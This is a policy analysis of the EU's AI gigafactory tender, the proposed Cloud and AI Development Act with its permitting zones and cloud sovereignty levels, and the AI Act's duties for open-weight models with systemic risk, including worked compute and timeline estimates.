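- **5 November 2026:** EuroHPC moves the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 and keeps 3 December for large ones.
- **Latest change:** EuroHPC extends the deadline for large sites to 30 December 2026, according to the Spanish legal publication El Derecho (2026).

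As of early December 2026, 30 December and 4 February are the current deadlines.

EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) attributes the longer extension to member states needing time to complete their budget procedures and commit funds. ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) reported from Lisbon that Virkkunen called the delay very regrettable but said member states had asked for it to arrange financing and contracts. For the large sites, the reason was to give bidders more time to prepare.

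The budget problem was foreseeable. In March the European AI Forum pointed out that some countries had already adopted their 2026 budgets, and asked for more flexible payment schedules. Some governments also wanted to use money from the EU's post-pandemic recovery fund. The regulation allowed this only if they transferred the money to EuroHPC by 31 August 2026, a month after the tender opened.

Jan Kavalírek, who works on the gigafactory bid of the Czech company České Radiokomunikace, told Lupa.cz that another unexpected postponement did not look very professional and that a project of this kind needs predictable rules. EuroHPC told bidders that it would disregard all drafts and finished bids already in its system, so anyone who had prepared one early had to submit it again.

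EuroHPC aims to choose the winners in early 2027. At launch the Commission wanted the sites in operation by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026). The medium sites now look unlikely to meet that date. If EuroHPC signed their contracts in June 2027, the sites would have until December 2028 to open. Phase 2 can begin only once new EU money is available, and consortia then have up to 12 months to expand. Full-size gigafactories are therefore unlikely before 2029, unless private investors move faster.

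### What a 100,000-chip site could train

Suppose a developer has a full large site for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds), with 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second at 40% utilisation:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is about 31 times the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold. In phase 1, with 40,000 chips, the same developer would get 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

But public authorities could expect at most a share of the site's computing time equal to their share of the equipment cost, which is 17% for the EU alone and 34% with national money. Part of the time they buy will come as ready-to-use services, which do not help train a new model.

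| Part of the site available | Chips | FLOP in 90 days | Days to reach 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole site | 100,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 90 |
| EU and national share (34%) | 34,000 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 265 |
| The 60% of that share for developers | 20,400 | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 441 |
| EU share alone (17%) | 17,000 | 5.3 × 10²⁵ | 529 |

The true share depends on the prices bidders offer. In phase 1 of a large site, the EU and the host country would spend €400 million over five years. That would buy 34% of 40,000 H100-equivalents only if the price were no more than about €0.67 per H100-equivalent per hour. At twice that price, it would buy 17%.

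The timing of public access matters more than the total amount. A 34% share would entitle public buyers to the equivalent of 620 days of the whole site over five years, and a 90-day run on all 100,000 chips would use about 15% of that. The public share would be ample for a large training run if the operator agreed to clear the site for three months, though this would leave less time for universities and small firms.

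Under the tender, the operator is to give very heavy workloads a single, undivided block of computing power only on a "best-efforts basis", by mutual agreement and as far as possible, so it can refuse. A consortium with paying customers has good reasons to do so, and the public buyers would have little recourse.

Splitting a gigafactory across locations can reduce these figures further. A large project needs only 75,000 H100-equivalents at its main site and can count smaller sites towards the total of 100,000. Chips training one model must exchange results constantly and sit idle when the links between sites are slow, so the regulation requires very fast connections. If these are still too slow for a particular training method, the largest possible run is limited to the main site, which would provide 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. The 34% public share of that site would provide 7.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

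When a project's sites are in different countries, the EU divides its purchase between them. If two countries each have a full-size site of 75,000 H100-equivalents, each gets half of the EU money. A smaller second site gets money in proportion to its number of chips. If all the sites are in one country, the EU buys all its computing time at the largest one.

### Demand, size and American chips

Uncertain demand is probably the most serious problem. Three participants in the application process told Reporter that early enthusiasm was turning into doubt about the business model, according to Fakti.bg. Industry experts told the portal that very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. They also objected to an equal split between training and running models, because they estimated demand at 30% for training and 70% for running. This objection seems mistaken, because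 the tender's 50/50 split is between developer platforms and ready-to-use services, and developers can also run models on the platforms. The split covers only the publicly bought computing time, and the consortium can sell the rest for whatever its customers want.

Signed customers are better evidence for supporters to cite than the 77 expressions of interest, which took little effort to submit and committed nobody. České Radiokomunikace has agreements with the Spanish company Multiverse Computing and the German company Polarise, which together want to take tens of megawatts from its planned gigafactory. EuroHPC expects a medium site to need 15–30 MW in phase 1, so at least one bidder may fill its first phase without much difficulty. No bids had arrived three weeks before the original deadline, but companies often submit at the last moment, so the number of bids on 30 December will be more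 informative.

The company behind the Czech bid is already building the data centre near Prague that it would extend, and it will operate the centre even if the bid fails, according to e15's *Evropský sen o AI gigatovárnách vázne na papírování*. Public money would then buy computing time and perhaps a larger site, but the data centre would exist without it.

Critics also find the sites too small and too scattered. At the minimum sizes, the seven would together have 600,000 H100-equivalents and 930 MW. The two American sites in Snabe's comparison have 2.4 GW. A single site with all 600,000 H100-equivalents could train a model with six times as much compute as one large gigafactory could in the same time. The tender nonetheless favours spreading the chips out. EuroHPC expects the sites to be in at least seven member states, and evaluators will give higher marks to cross-border projects that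 serve more national AI communities. Every host country has to pay, so concentrating the chips would mean persuading several governments to finance a site in another country.

However, the sites could be larger than the minimum. One AMD chip on the tender's list uses 2.5 kW and counts as 6.8 H100s. Even if chips used only half of a large site's 150 MW, the site could hold 30,000 of them, or 204,000 H100-equivalents. Bidders for large sites earn extra points, but no extra EU money, for capacity up to 200,000 H100-equivalents. The Commission based its minimums on JUPITER rather than on the foreign sites gigafactories would compete with, and the minimums will look even smaller beside those sites by 2029.

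Virkkunen acknowledged in December 2025 that the EU could not yet design and make the chips its AI gigafactories need and planned to buy them abroad. According to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, the Commission hopes that steady, large-scale demand will encourage European companies to design processors and eventually lead to production in the EU. The tender does little to create that demand, since it only encourages bidders to consider European chips by phase 2. Supply chain security, including a bidder's plans for export controls, is worth at most 1.6 of the 100 points in the final ranking.

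The tender has stricter terms for software. Bidders should have a European-controlled set of cloud and AI software running within the fourth year after opening. Public payments stop after five years, so the first contract could be mostly over before the software is in place.

American chips are a more limited dependence than American cloud services. A chip already running in Finland or Spain is hard to take back, although the site would still need spare parts, software updates and, after a few years, new chips. A cloud provider can close an account the same day, so the exception for hyperscalers matters more. Renting to one of them may be the easiest way to fill a gigafactory, but the rented part would add little to European control. In *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), the digital policy organisation Open Future describes the public contribution as "guaranteed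 demand" and considers the plan a risky way to pursue sovereignty.

### Safety and security conditions

Operators must screen all requests for access to a gigafactory, including requests for capacity that a hyperscaler rents and resells. If an agreement with a non-EU entity could affect the EU's strategic interests or security, the public governance body must approve it in advance. For sensitive work, such as simulations of critical infrastructure or research with both civilian and military uses, the operator must add physical protection and follow NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law for important services. Sites need not be able to handle classified information.

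These rules mainly concern who the users are and who could gain access to their data. Much less of the tender concerns what users build. Sites must comply with the AI Act, and evaluators give credit for safety filters and auditing tools in the ready-to-use services. But under the minimum requirements, operators do not have to ask for a safety plan before a very large training run, test the resulting model for dangerous capabilities or tell the AI Office that such a run is under way. A developer using all of a 100,000-chip site would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days. The AI Act would then place duties on the developer, but the minimum requirements give the site's operator no specific task in checking that the developer fulfils those duties.

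## The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act: faster building and rules on foreign control

The gigafactory tender covers at most seven sites, whereas the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), which the European Commission proposed on 3 June 2026, would speed up permits for data centres throughout the EU. The other half of the Act would limit which cloud services public bodies may buy, to prevent foreign governments and companies from reading those bodies' data or cutting off their service.

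The provisions on faster building and those on foreign control are largely separate. An American company could build a data centre under the faster procedure, and a European cloud provider could meet the strictest rules on foreign control using a data centre it opened ten years ago. CADA also provides little funding of its own. The Commission describes it as mainly a legal framework that would draw on existing or planned EU programmes, and wants 25 staff to run it. The proposal had a slow start inside the Commission. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal quality controller, gave the impact assessment a positive verdict on 8 May 2026 but still asked for improvements, in a document labelled its third opinion, *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

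### Acceleration zones and the 12-month limit

Under Article 10, every member state where companies are adding data-centre capacity would have to designate at least one "acceleration zone" within six months of the law's entry into force. It would have to consider the power grid, network connections, possible uses for waste heat and environmental effects when choosing the area, and prefer former industrial land to open countryside.

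The main advantage of a zone is the "aggregated baseline permit" in Article 13. The authorities would carry out the environmental and planning assessments once for the whole zone and issue a single permit covering what most data centres there need. A developer would apply only for what is specific to its installation. The authorities would have to decide within 12 months of receiving a complete application, compared with the current average of about 48 months.

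Zone projects would also qualify for faster environmental procedures under a separate regulation, which was still a proposal in June. Developers could ask for help from a "single information point", an office that coordinates their dealings with authorities.

Article 13 of the draft sets no deadline for issuing the baseline permit, although the faster procedure depends on that permit. It also does not treat a project as approved if the authorities miss the 12-month limit. The draft's dates do not match, since the zones would be due after six months but the regulation as a whole would apply only after a year. Parliament and the Council will presumably correct that mismatch.

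### Strategic projects and monitoring

Article 14 would let the Commission designate individual data centres as "strategic projects". A project must meet at least two of five criteria:

- It supports essential public services, such as research, healthcare or public safety.
- It has highly sustainable or innovative features.
- It helps to keep the electricity grid secure and stable.
- It uses chips, servers or quantum computers designed or made in the EU.
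- It relieves a major local shortage of computing capacity and contributes significantly to the local economy.

None of these criteria requires a minimum size, a focus on AI or a European owner. The chip criterion could be easy to meet, because it also covers chips used in "data centre facility management". A developer could perhaps satisfy it by using European controller chips in the cooling system, even if all the processors in the servers were American.

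The benefits of the label are less definite than those of a zone. Member states could support strategic projects within EU limits on state aid, and the projects could also receive EU funding under the rules of each programme. The law firm Arthur Cox lists an 18-month limit on permits for strategic projects outside the zones, but Article 14 contains no such limit. The figure may come from the financial statement attached to the proposal, which sets a general objective that by 2030 operators should obtain all their permits in less than 18 months.

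Article 15 would have the Commission monitor the EU's computing capacity, the demand for data centres and the gap between them. The Commission could then recommend measures, but a member state that fell behind would face no penalty. The monitoring could still be useful, because the indicators listed in the financial statement include AI compute in FLOP, the EU's share of world capacity, how much of the installed capacity is in use and how much of it European providers own.

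### One 300 MW data centre, step by step

The EU aims to adopt CADA in the last quarter of 2027, according to Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act*. If it enters into force on 1 January 2028, the zones would be due by 1 July 2028. If the authorities then needed a year for the assessments and the baseline permit, a company could apply on 1 July 2029 to build a 300 MW data centre, which would have twice the minimum power of a large gigafactory. The company would have its answer by 1 July 2030.

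A competitor that applied under the ordinary rules in December 2026 and waited the average 48 months would get its permit in December 2030, only five months later. CADA would so do little for sites that Europe wants in operation by 2030. Companies that apply once the zones and baseline permits exist would save the full three years.

Even then, the permit is only one of the things the company is waiting for. The baseline permit does not cover the connection to the grid, which the proposal's recitals (the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's provisions) expressly exclude. If the company applies for its permit and its grid connection on the same day, and builds while it waits for the connection, then:

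time to opening = the longer of (permit + construction) and (grid connection)

With two years of construction, a cut in the permit time from 48 months to 12 has very different effects depending on the grid.

| Wait for the grid | Opens after, with a 48-month permit | Opens after, with a 12-month permit | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 72 months | 36 months | 36 months |
| 60 months | 72 months | 60 months | 12 months |
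| 84 months | 84 months | 84 months | none |

CADA would address grid constraints indirectly. Member states would analyse each zone's energy needs "where appropriate", and grid operators would have to take due account of the results in their plans. The single information point could help companies apply for a connection, but nobody would be required to build a line by a certain date. Companies could not reserve capacity in a zone speculatively, which should help if the company's 300 MW connection is stuck behind projects that may never go ahead.

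Diego Solier, the Spanish MEP who leads the work on CADA in Parliament's industry committee, seems to agree that this is the weak point. Sur in English's *EU aims to boost tech sector with more investment and less bureaucracy* reports that he considers connecting projects to the grid one of Europe's main energy problems. He wants authorities to rank projects by what they contribute to the country and region, not only by application date. That could move a well-prepared 300 MW project up the queue, or move it down because data centres of this size employ few people for the power they use.

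The company still has to find electricity for the site, which would use about 2.6 terawatt-hours a year at full power (300 MW × 8,760 hours). The recitals call on member states to remove unjustified barriers to long-term contracts between data centres and power producers. Such contracts help builders by making prices predictable, but they do not make power cheap.

Finance is the third problem. EuroHPC roughly estimates that a gigafactory would cost at least €4–5 billion, so a site with twice the power could cost €8–10 billion. A quicker permit reduces the risk for lenders and the interest a company pays while it waits, but it doesn't bring in customers. With strategic status, the company could apply for EU support, but most of that money depends on the next EU budget.

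The European Data Centre Association welcomed the zones and the simpler permits, according to Data Centre & Network News' *EUDCA welcomes European cloud and AI plans*. The association also called for continued investment in the grid, measures against skills shortages, and better access to renewable energy and to non-drinking water for cooling.

The Centre for Future Generations has proposed a narrower instrument, Special Compute Zones, for large AI data centres. CADA's zones are open to data centres of every kind, including those that store files or run business software. Where power is scarce, a zone with 400 MW to spare could fill up with ordinary data centres before a 300 MW AI project arrives. The Commission also wants capacity spread more evenly across Europe, whereas large AI sites are best placed where power is plentiful. But a general zone is easier to justify to local people and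 to governments that have no AI developer to attract, and most of the computing that businesses need is not frontier training. Article 10 lets member states set a minimum size for facilities, so a state could combine the two approaches by reserving one of its zones for very large sites.

### Four levels of protection

European governments have promoted "sovereign" clouds for years without agreeing on what the word means, and the second half of CADA starts from this problem. According to Raconteur, the head of Gaia-X, an earlier European cloud project, later acknowledged that the project had never had a common definition.

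Article 16 would create four "Union assurance levels". The European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set out what a cloud provider must do to reach each one.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The provider itself | Independent auditor | Independent auditor | Independent auditor |
| Can a foreign company control the provider? | Yes, with one condition | Yes, if it cannot access data or disrupt the service | Only if the Commission has recognised its country | No |
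| Staff | Support from outside the EU possible, with safeguards | In the EU | EU citizens in the EU | EU citizens in the EU |
| Cybersecurity | State-of-the-art standards | "Substantial" certificate | "Substantial" certificate | "High" certificate |
| Foreign software | No special rule | Audits of security-relevant code, and a plan for replacing it | As level 2 | No foreign control over its development |

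At every level, the provider must have a legal base in the EU and keep its infrastructure there. Customer data must generally stay in the EU, although a public body can ask for an exception at the lower levels. From level 2 upwards, nobody may use data generated by a service to train an AI system operated by a foreign company or government.

The condition for foreign-controlled providers at level 1 is that no law in their home country requires them to report software vulnerabilities to the authorities there before anyone is known to have exploited them. This probably rules out Chinese-controlled providers, because China has had such a rule since 2021. American companies should have little trouble with level 1.

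Level 2 is harder for American companies to reach than it first appears. The provider has to prove that neither its foreign owner nor a foreign government can obtain customer data or interrupt the service. Auditors should ask for proof, among other evidence, that the provider is "unable to comply, legally, technically and operationally" with a foreign request for data. An American group may be able to meet the technical requirement, for example by leaving the encryption keys with the customer. It is less clear whether it can meet the legal one, because the US Cloud Act lets American authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad. According to Mondaq's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers*, the Commission's Henna Virkkunen said that this law makes the stricter requirements difficult to meet. Mondaq nonetheless expects companies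 with separate European cloud operations to reach level 2, and perhaps level 3.

For levels 3 and 4, auditors would examine every shareholder with at least 5% of the capital or votes, along with vetoes, rights to appoint directors, large loans and very long supply contracts. A company owned entirely by Europeans could therefore fail if it depended heavily enough on one foreign supplier or lender.

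Under Article 18, the Commission could open level 3 to companies from particular countries. A country must have an EU decision that it protects personal data adequately, keep its own cloud market open to EU providers and give them equal access to public contracts. It must also have no laws that let it access data improperly, force a provider to interrupt service or hold back state-of-the-art technology. The condition on technology seems to cover export controls.

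Another condition, possibly the hardest to meet, is that the country must not be able to make a provider enforce sanctions or embargoes unless those measures are also legitimate under EU or national law. Read strictly, this could exclude even close partners with their own sanctions laws, such as the UK and Japan, which the Commission consulted before making the proposal. The United States seems unlikely to qualify under its current laws.

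A provider would apply for recognition in the member state where it has its head office. The authority there would have 60 days to assess the evidence, and the other member states would then have 60 days to object. If they could not agree, the Commission could make a binding decision. Because one authority would lead each case, providers would have some reason to base themselves in a lenient country. Other states could reduce that risk by objecting, but only if their officials had time to read foreign audit files.

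### What a public body would have to buy

Under Article 29, member states would assess which public activities are important for public order, including activities in sectors such as energy, health and transport, and decide whether each needs level 2, 3 or 4. They would have to do this within a year of the law's entry into force and repeat it every two years. The Commission would set the method and could overrule a level it considered inappropriate. Article 30 would then require public bodies to buy services of at least the chosen level for these activities. The minimum for all other activities would be level 1.

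A regional emergency service that answers calls and dispatches ambulances, for example, handles medical details and callers' locations, and people could die if it were interrupted for a few minutes. In its memorandum, the Commission lists emergency management among the activities it wants to protect. The government might choose level 3 for the dispatch system, while the service's public website and staff training might need only level 1.

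Three companies bid to host the dispatch system. The European subsidiary of an American cloud company has reached level 2, so it cannot compete, whatever its price. A joint venture under European control that runs American software has reached level 3 and can compete. So can a European company that relies on open-source software and has reached level 4, because each level includes the requirements of those below it.

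If the contract counts as "innovative", a term CADA doesn't define, Article 32 also requires the service to give each bid credit for its contribution to the European cloud and AI industry. The recitals suggest at most 15 of 120 points for this. Suppose the joint venture scores 92 of the other 105 points, which cover price and quality, and 5 for its European contribution, for a total of 97. The European company scores 84 and the full 15, so it wins with 99. Article 32 states that this criterion must not be "decisive", but it can decide a close contest.

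The emergency service could set these rules aside if no recognised service met its needs and no reasonable alternative existed, if a similar tender in the previous year had attracted no suitable bids, or if following them would involve "disproportionate cost". The draft gives no figure for disproportionate cost, so the emergency service would have to guess whether level 3 bids that were 30% more expensive would qualify.

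If the dispatch system already runs on a level 2 cloud, the service would have at most 12 months to move it. That may be tight for a system that has to keep running, especially if many public bodies in the same country are looking for a level 3 provider at the same time.

Private companies in critical sectors could carry out similar assessments voluntarily under Article 31. The Commission could later require them to do so through additional rules.

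### Discrimination, and access to the best technology

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Amazon and Google, objects that the rules would discriminate against foreign suppliers.

Techzine's *EU cloud plans in CADA are ambitious, but spare the US* gives reasons to doubt that the rules would restrict American cloud companies very severely. The companies face no explicit ban, a buyer can plead disproportionate cost, and European bidders gain only 15 points out of 120. These reasons are good ones for levels 1 and 2, where a foreign company can qualify by changing how it operates. They are weaker for levels 3 and 4, where the test is who controls the company. An American company fails that test however secure its service is, unless the Commission recognises the United States.

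The legal dispute will therefore probably depend on whether the different treatment is justified. The Commission relies on an exception in the World Trade Organization's agreement on public procurement, which permits measures necessary to protect public order. A narrow restriction for the police and the armed forces would be easier to defend as necessary than one that covered most hospitals and ministries, so it matters how often governments use the upper levels. The Commission expects about 1% of public services, including defence, to need level 4, according to Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*. Level 3 could affect a much larger share of public contracts, according to Mondaq.

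Mikołaj Barczentewicz of the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research organisation, objects instead that Europe could lose access to the best compute and models. Raconteur similarly warns that public bodies may have to use certified providers that cannot run demanding AI workloads. According to Raconteur, ICLE thinks more providers, such as joint ventures with American companies, could qualify as sovereign if the definition counted performance and resilience.

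CADA already partly does this, since its annexes allow joint ventures between EU and foreign companies to qualify. But level 3 requires the joint venture to be under European control, and an American partner may not want to hand over its newest technology on those terms. The risk seems greatest for AI models that developers offer only through American clouds. A ministry could not use such a model for work that needed level 3 unless the developer let a European provider host it.

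Supporters can answer that access is already less secure than it looks. Mondaq notes that a leading American AI model was suddenly suspended nine days after the Commission published its package. The suspension is strong evidence of dependence but weaker evidence for the assurance levels, because they would not have kept that model available.

### Models, weights and the high-security data centre

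The assurance levels only partly cover AI. CADA's definition of a cloud service includes on-demand access to an AI system that a provider hosts remotely. According to the recitals, the service includes only the delivery of the system, not the AI system itself or its underlying model. A public body could therefore run an open-weight model from any country, including the US or China, on a level 4 cloud, even though the provider would have to be European and its staff EU citizens.

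This suits a strategy based on open-weight models, but an auditor could confirm that no foreign company controls the servers without learning whether the model contains hidden faults or behaves safely.

The text is not entirely consistent about excluding models. The exclusion appears in a recital, which guides the interpretation of a law but cannot override its articles. Meanwhile, the annexes suggest that auditors check for misuse of customer data by asking for documents on a model's version and training sources, and for records showing that developers built and tested it in the EU. Few foreign models would pass if an auditor took the request for those records literally. Parliament and the Council could resolve the inconsistency by moving the exclusion into an article.

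European models would get some help in public tenders, since Article 32 applies to AI systems as well as cloud services. A buyer could reward the use of models developed in the EU, among other things, but only within the same small number of points, and could still choose a foreign model.

CADA does not require large training sites to protect model weights. Theft is a serious risk during training and before release, when a copy would give the thief the developer's whole investment. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes per parameter, takes up 2 terabytes, which a thief could copy in about 27 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second.

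Several provisions come close to requiring security at data centres that train AI models. Cloud services at level 4 need a "high" cybersecurity certificate and, where they handle classified information, staff with security clearance. But the levels apply only to services sold to public bodies, so a private developer training a model on its own chips would not have to meet them. The conditions for acceleration zones concern sustainability and fair access. In the criteria for strategic projects, security means the security of public services and the electricity grid. One of the research programmes in the annexes would make data centres more resistant to physical and cyber attacks, and a recital calls for "highly secured computing infrastructures" for defence AI, but neither creates a duty for operators. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to protect them, but it does not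 specify how data centres must be built.

A dedicated high-security data centre, another proposal in the European debate, would fill part of this gap. Its builders could limit how much data can leave the site, screen everyone with access to the machines and keep the most sensitive systems off the internet. These measures are much easier to design in from the start than to add to a working commercial site. But they make research slower and more expensive, so developers would probably use such a site only if they feared theft or a government required it.

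If a developer plans to publish a model's weights, this protection would be useful only before release, while the developer tests the model and decides whether publishing it is safe. If the tests revealed a dangerous capability after someone had stolen the model, a decision not to publish it would come too late. Parliament and the Council could use CADA to encourage secure construction without new spending by adding security to the criteria for strategic projects.

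### Foreign chips and the Chips Act 2.0

The annexes exclude hardware from the assurance levels, so a level 4 cloud could run entirely on American chips. Because Europe cannot yet supply the AI processors itself, a stricter rule would have left level 4 without any service capable of advanced AI.

Exempting chips may not be enough, because they need software to work. Level 4 forbids foreign control over the development and maintenance of software components, and Nvidia alone controls much of the software for its processors. If auditors applied the rule to that software, an AI service on Nvidia chips could not reach level 4. ICLE's concern about losing the best compute would then be justified, at least for defence and the few other activities at that level. An explicit exception for chip software would solve the problem, but it would let an American company keep control of a critical part of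 Europe's most protected clouds.

The Chips Act 2.0, which the Commission proposed in the same package, covers hardware. It is meant to promote investment in advanced chips, make supply chains more resilient, and create demand by bringing chipmakers closer to the industries that buy from them. According to Großwald, it would also make it easier for the EU to invest directly in cross-border semiconductor projects. Raconteur gives the second quarter of 2027 as the target for its adoption, about half a year before the target for CADA.

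CADA is supposed to provide some of the demand. It would support the development of AI servers built on European processors, and public buyers could reward bidders for using European hardware "to the greatest extent feasible". Where that isn't feasible, they could give credit for foreign hardware that makes supply more secure. These incentives are modest, and a new AI processor takes years to design and manufacture. Buyers also need software for it that developers are willing to use. The data centres that CADA helps to build before 2030 will almost certainly depend on imported chips.

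### Where the proposal stands

Solier and his co-rapporteur, the Dutch Green MEP Reinier van Lanschot, presented a joint draft report on 11 November 2026. Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) notes that the draft isn't Parliament's final position. Parliament's committees were due to discuss it on 1 December, according to Key4biz's *Cloud e AI, la bozza di relazione congiunta all'Europarlamento*.

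The draft would tighten the rules on foreign control. The two MEPs fear "label shopping", in which providers seek out the most lenient authority, and want accredited auditors to apply common standards. techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs* explains that they would also replace much of the member states' discretion with a fixed EU list of which sectors need which level, so a hospital in Portugal would face the same requirement as one in Poland. But a list is slower to adapt than a national assessment, and governments are protective of their responsibility for security.

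In a larger change, private companies in highly critical sectors would have to assess their use of cloud services and decide whether any of it needs level 2, 3 or 4. The duty would apply to particular activities, so an electricity company might need a level 3 cloud for controlling its network but not for its payroll. The requirement would give European cloud providers many more potential customers, which is part of the purpose. Van Lanschot said that European companies are asking for customers, not subsidies. The requirement would also make any shortage of qualified providers more serious.

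The MEPs support the zones and faster permits for data centres, but want the authorities to inform local communities before choosing an area, and want those communities to benefit directly. Consultation takes time at the start but may save time later if it prevents court cases, which the 12-month limit does not shorten.

The Council does not appear to have adopted a position yet, but Italy's comments give an early indication of what governments may ask for. Key4biz's *CADA, ecco cosa non piace alle big tech* reports that Angelo Borrelli, head of the Italian government's digital department, welcomed the proposal at a hearing in October and accepted the case for acting at EU level. He also said the negotiations must clarify how some provisions fit with national and regional responsibilities.

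If CADA entered into force in January 2028 with its present deadlines, governments would finish their first risk assessments by January 2029. Public bodies that had to change provider could then take up to a year, so some would remain on their current clouds until early 2030.

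## What the AI Act requires of open-weight models

CADA's assurance levels would apply to the company that runs the servers, while the AI Act sets the rules for the model itself. A developer that publishes its model's weights is exempt from some of the Act's paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk. In that case, the developer has the same duties as one that keeps its weights secret.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance. This grace period could cover quite recent releases, because the Commission treats everything a developer builds on the same large pre-training run as one model throughout its life, according to its July 2025 guidelines. A developer that first published a model in early 2025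 could perhaps release a much better version in early December 2026 and still have almost eight months to comply.

### When publishing the weights earns an exemption

The 10²³ FLOP criterion for a general-purpose model is only indicative. A model below it also counts as general-purpose if, exceptionally, it can perform a wide range of tasks well. The duties begin once the developer supplies the model in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Uploading the weights to a public repository is enough. The duties then fall on the developer, as the model's "provider", and not on the repository that hosts the file.

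The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, contains most of the basic duties. These duties vary by type of model.

| Duty | Closed model | Open model that meets the conditions | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
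| Authorised representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

The Act waives the documentation duties on the theory that a published model is already transparent. It keeps the duties on copyright and training data because the weights reveal little about either. The transparency theory is only partly convincing, because the technical documentation would include the developer's test methods and results, which can't be determined from the weights.

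The exemption covers only models with public weights and a free and open-source licence. Developers can still verify who downloads a model, as long as they don't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. They can also forbid uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and objective. Developers would have grounds to sue a company that breaks such a restriction, but it will not deter criminals.

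A developer loses the exemption if it makes money from access to the model, for example by charging commercial users, requiring users to buy support, or offering the model only on its own website, which carries advertising. It may sell optional support or a premium version. Demanding personal data in return for a download also counts as making money from access, unless the developer uses the data strictly for the model's security. The developer may therefore check users' identities for that purpose, but can't use the results for marketing.

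Legal scholars have criticised the Act for not defining open source precisely. Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, argues that this encourages companies to build "openish" systems. Before the guidelines appeared, De Gregorio (2025) argued in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that most open-weight models would not qualify for the exemption if it required developers to release their training data, but that highly capable models might escape scrutiny if releasing the weights were enough.

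The guidelines adopt the looser reading. The danger is smaller than De Gregorio feared, because no licence exempts a model that the law classifies as a systemic risk. So much depends on whether the law classifies the right models as systemic risks.

### When the exemption ends

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a model with high impact capabilities. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office.

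A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Since developers reserve their chips in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main training run starts. The Commission should therefore hear about a very large open model well before anyone can download it.

The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but it has the burden of proof and must fulfil its duties while the Commission decides. It can't rely on its safeguards, because in the Commission's view a model with good safeguards still poses risks that need managing. It has a better chance if it can show that the model is no longer near the frontier. What counts as "most advanced" changes over time, so a model that was dangerous by 2024 standards may be ordinary in 2026. An open model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a fifteenth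 of what a full large gigafactory could provide in 90 days, might have a reasonable case. If the Commission agreed, the open-source exemption could apply to the model again.

Article 55 adds four duties for developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it; assess and mitigate systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattacks (Osborne, *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, 2025). The duty to mitigate covers risks from a model's use as well as its development (SpringLex, *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, 2024). The developer of an open model is therefore responsible for mitigating risks that arise on other people's machines, which it does not control.

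In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, drafters of the Code of Practice's safety chapter said they had assumed that only about 5–15 providers would have to meet these requirements. The threshold may already be too low to keep the number that small. Osborne cites an Epoch AI count of 25 models above 10²⁵ FLOP in February 2025, and training runs have grown since. Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the text of July 2026 still has the original figure. Raising it would exempt models that are now ordinary, but it would also miss more of the efficient models that need less compute to become dangerous.

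### What the Code of Practice says about published weights

The Act states the duties in a few lines, so developers look for the detail in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which sets out ten commitments on safety and security. Most apply to both open and closed models, but they have different consequences for a developer that wants to publish its weights.

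The most important step comes before release, when the developer defines measurable levels of capability for each systemic risk and decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for errors and for safeguards that people disable. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must reduce it before release or withhold the model. The developer must normally send the AI Office a report with the evidence by the time the model reaches the market, but a developer acting in good faith may send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 working days later. The AI Office could therefore receive the full evidence on an open model three weeks after the weights became public.

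Safeguards must withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". This standard is demanding for an open model because a company can filter requests and close accounts when it runs the model itself, but not when someone else runs the weights. The developer would have to show either that the safeguards inside the model are very hard to remove or that the model is acceptably safe without them. The Code leaves open whether any technique can meet the first condition.

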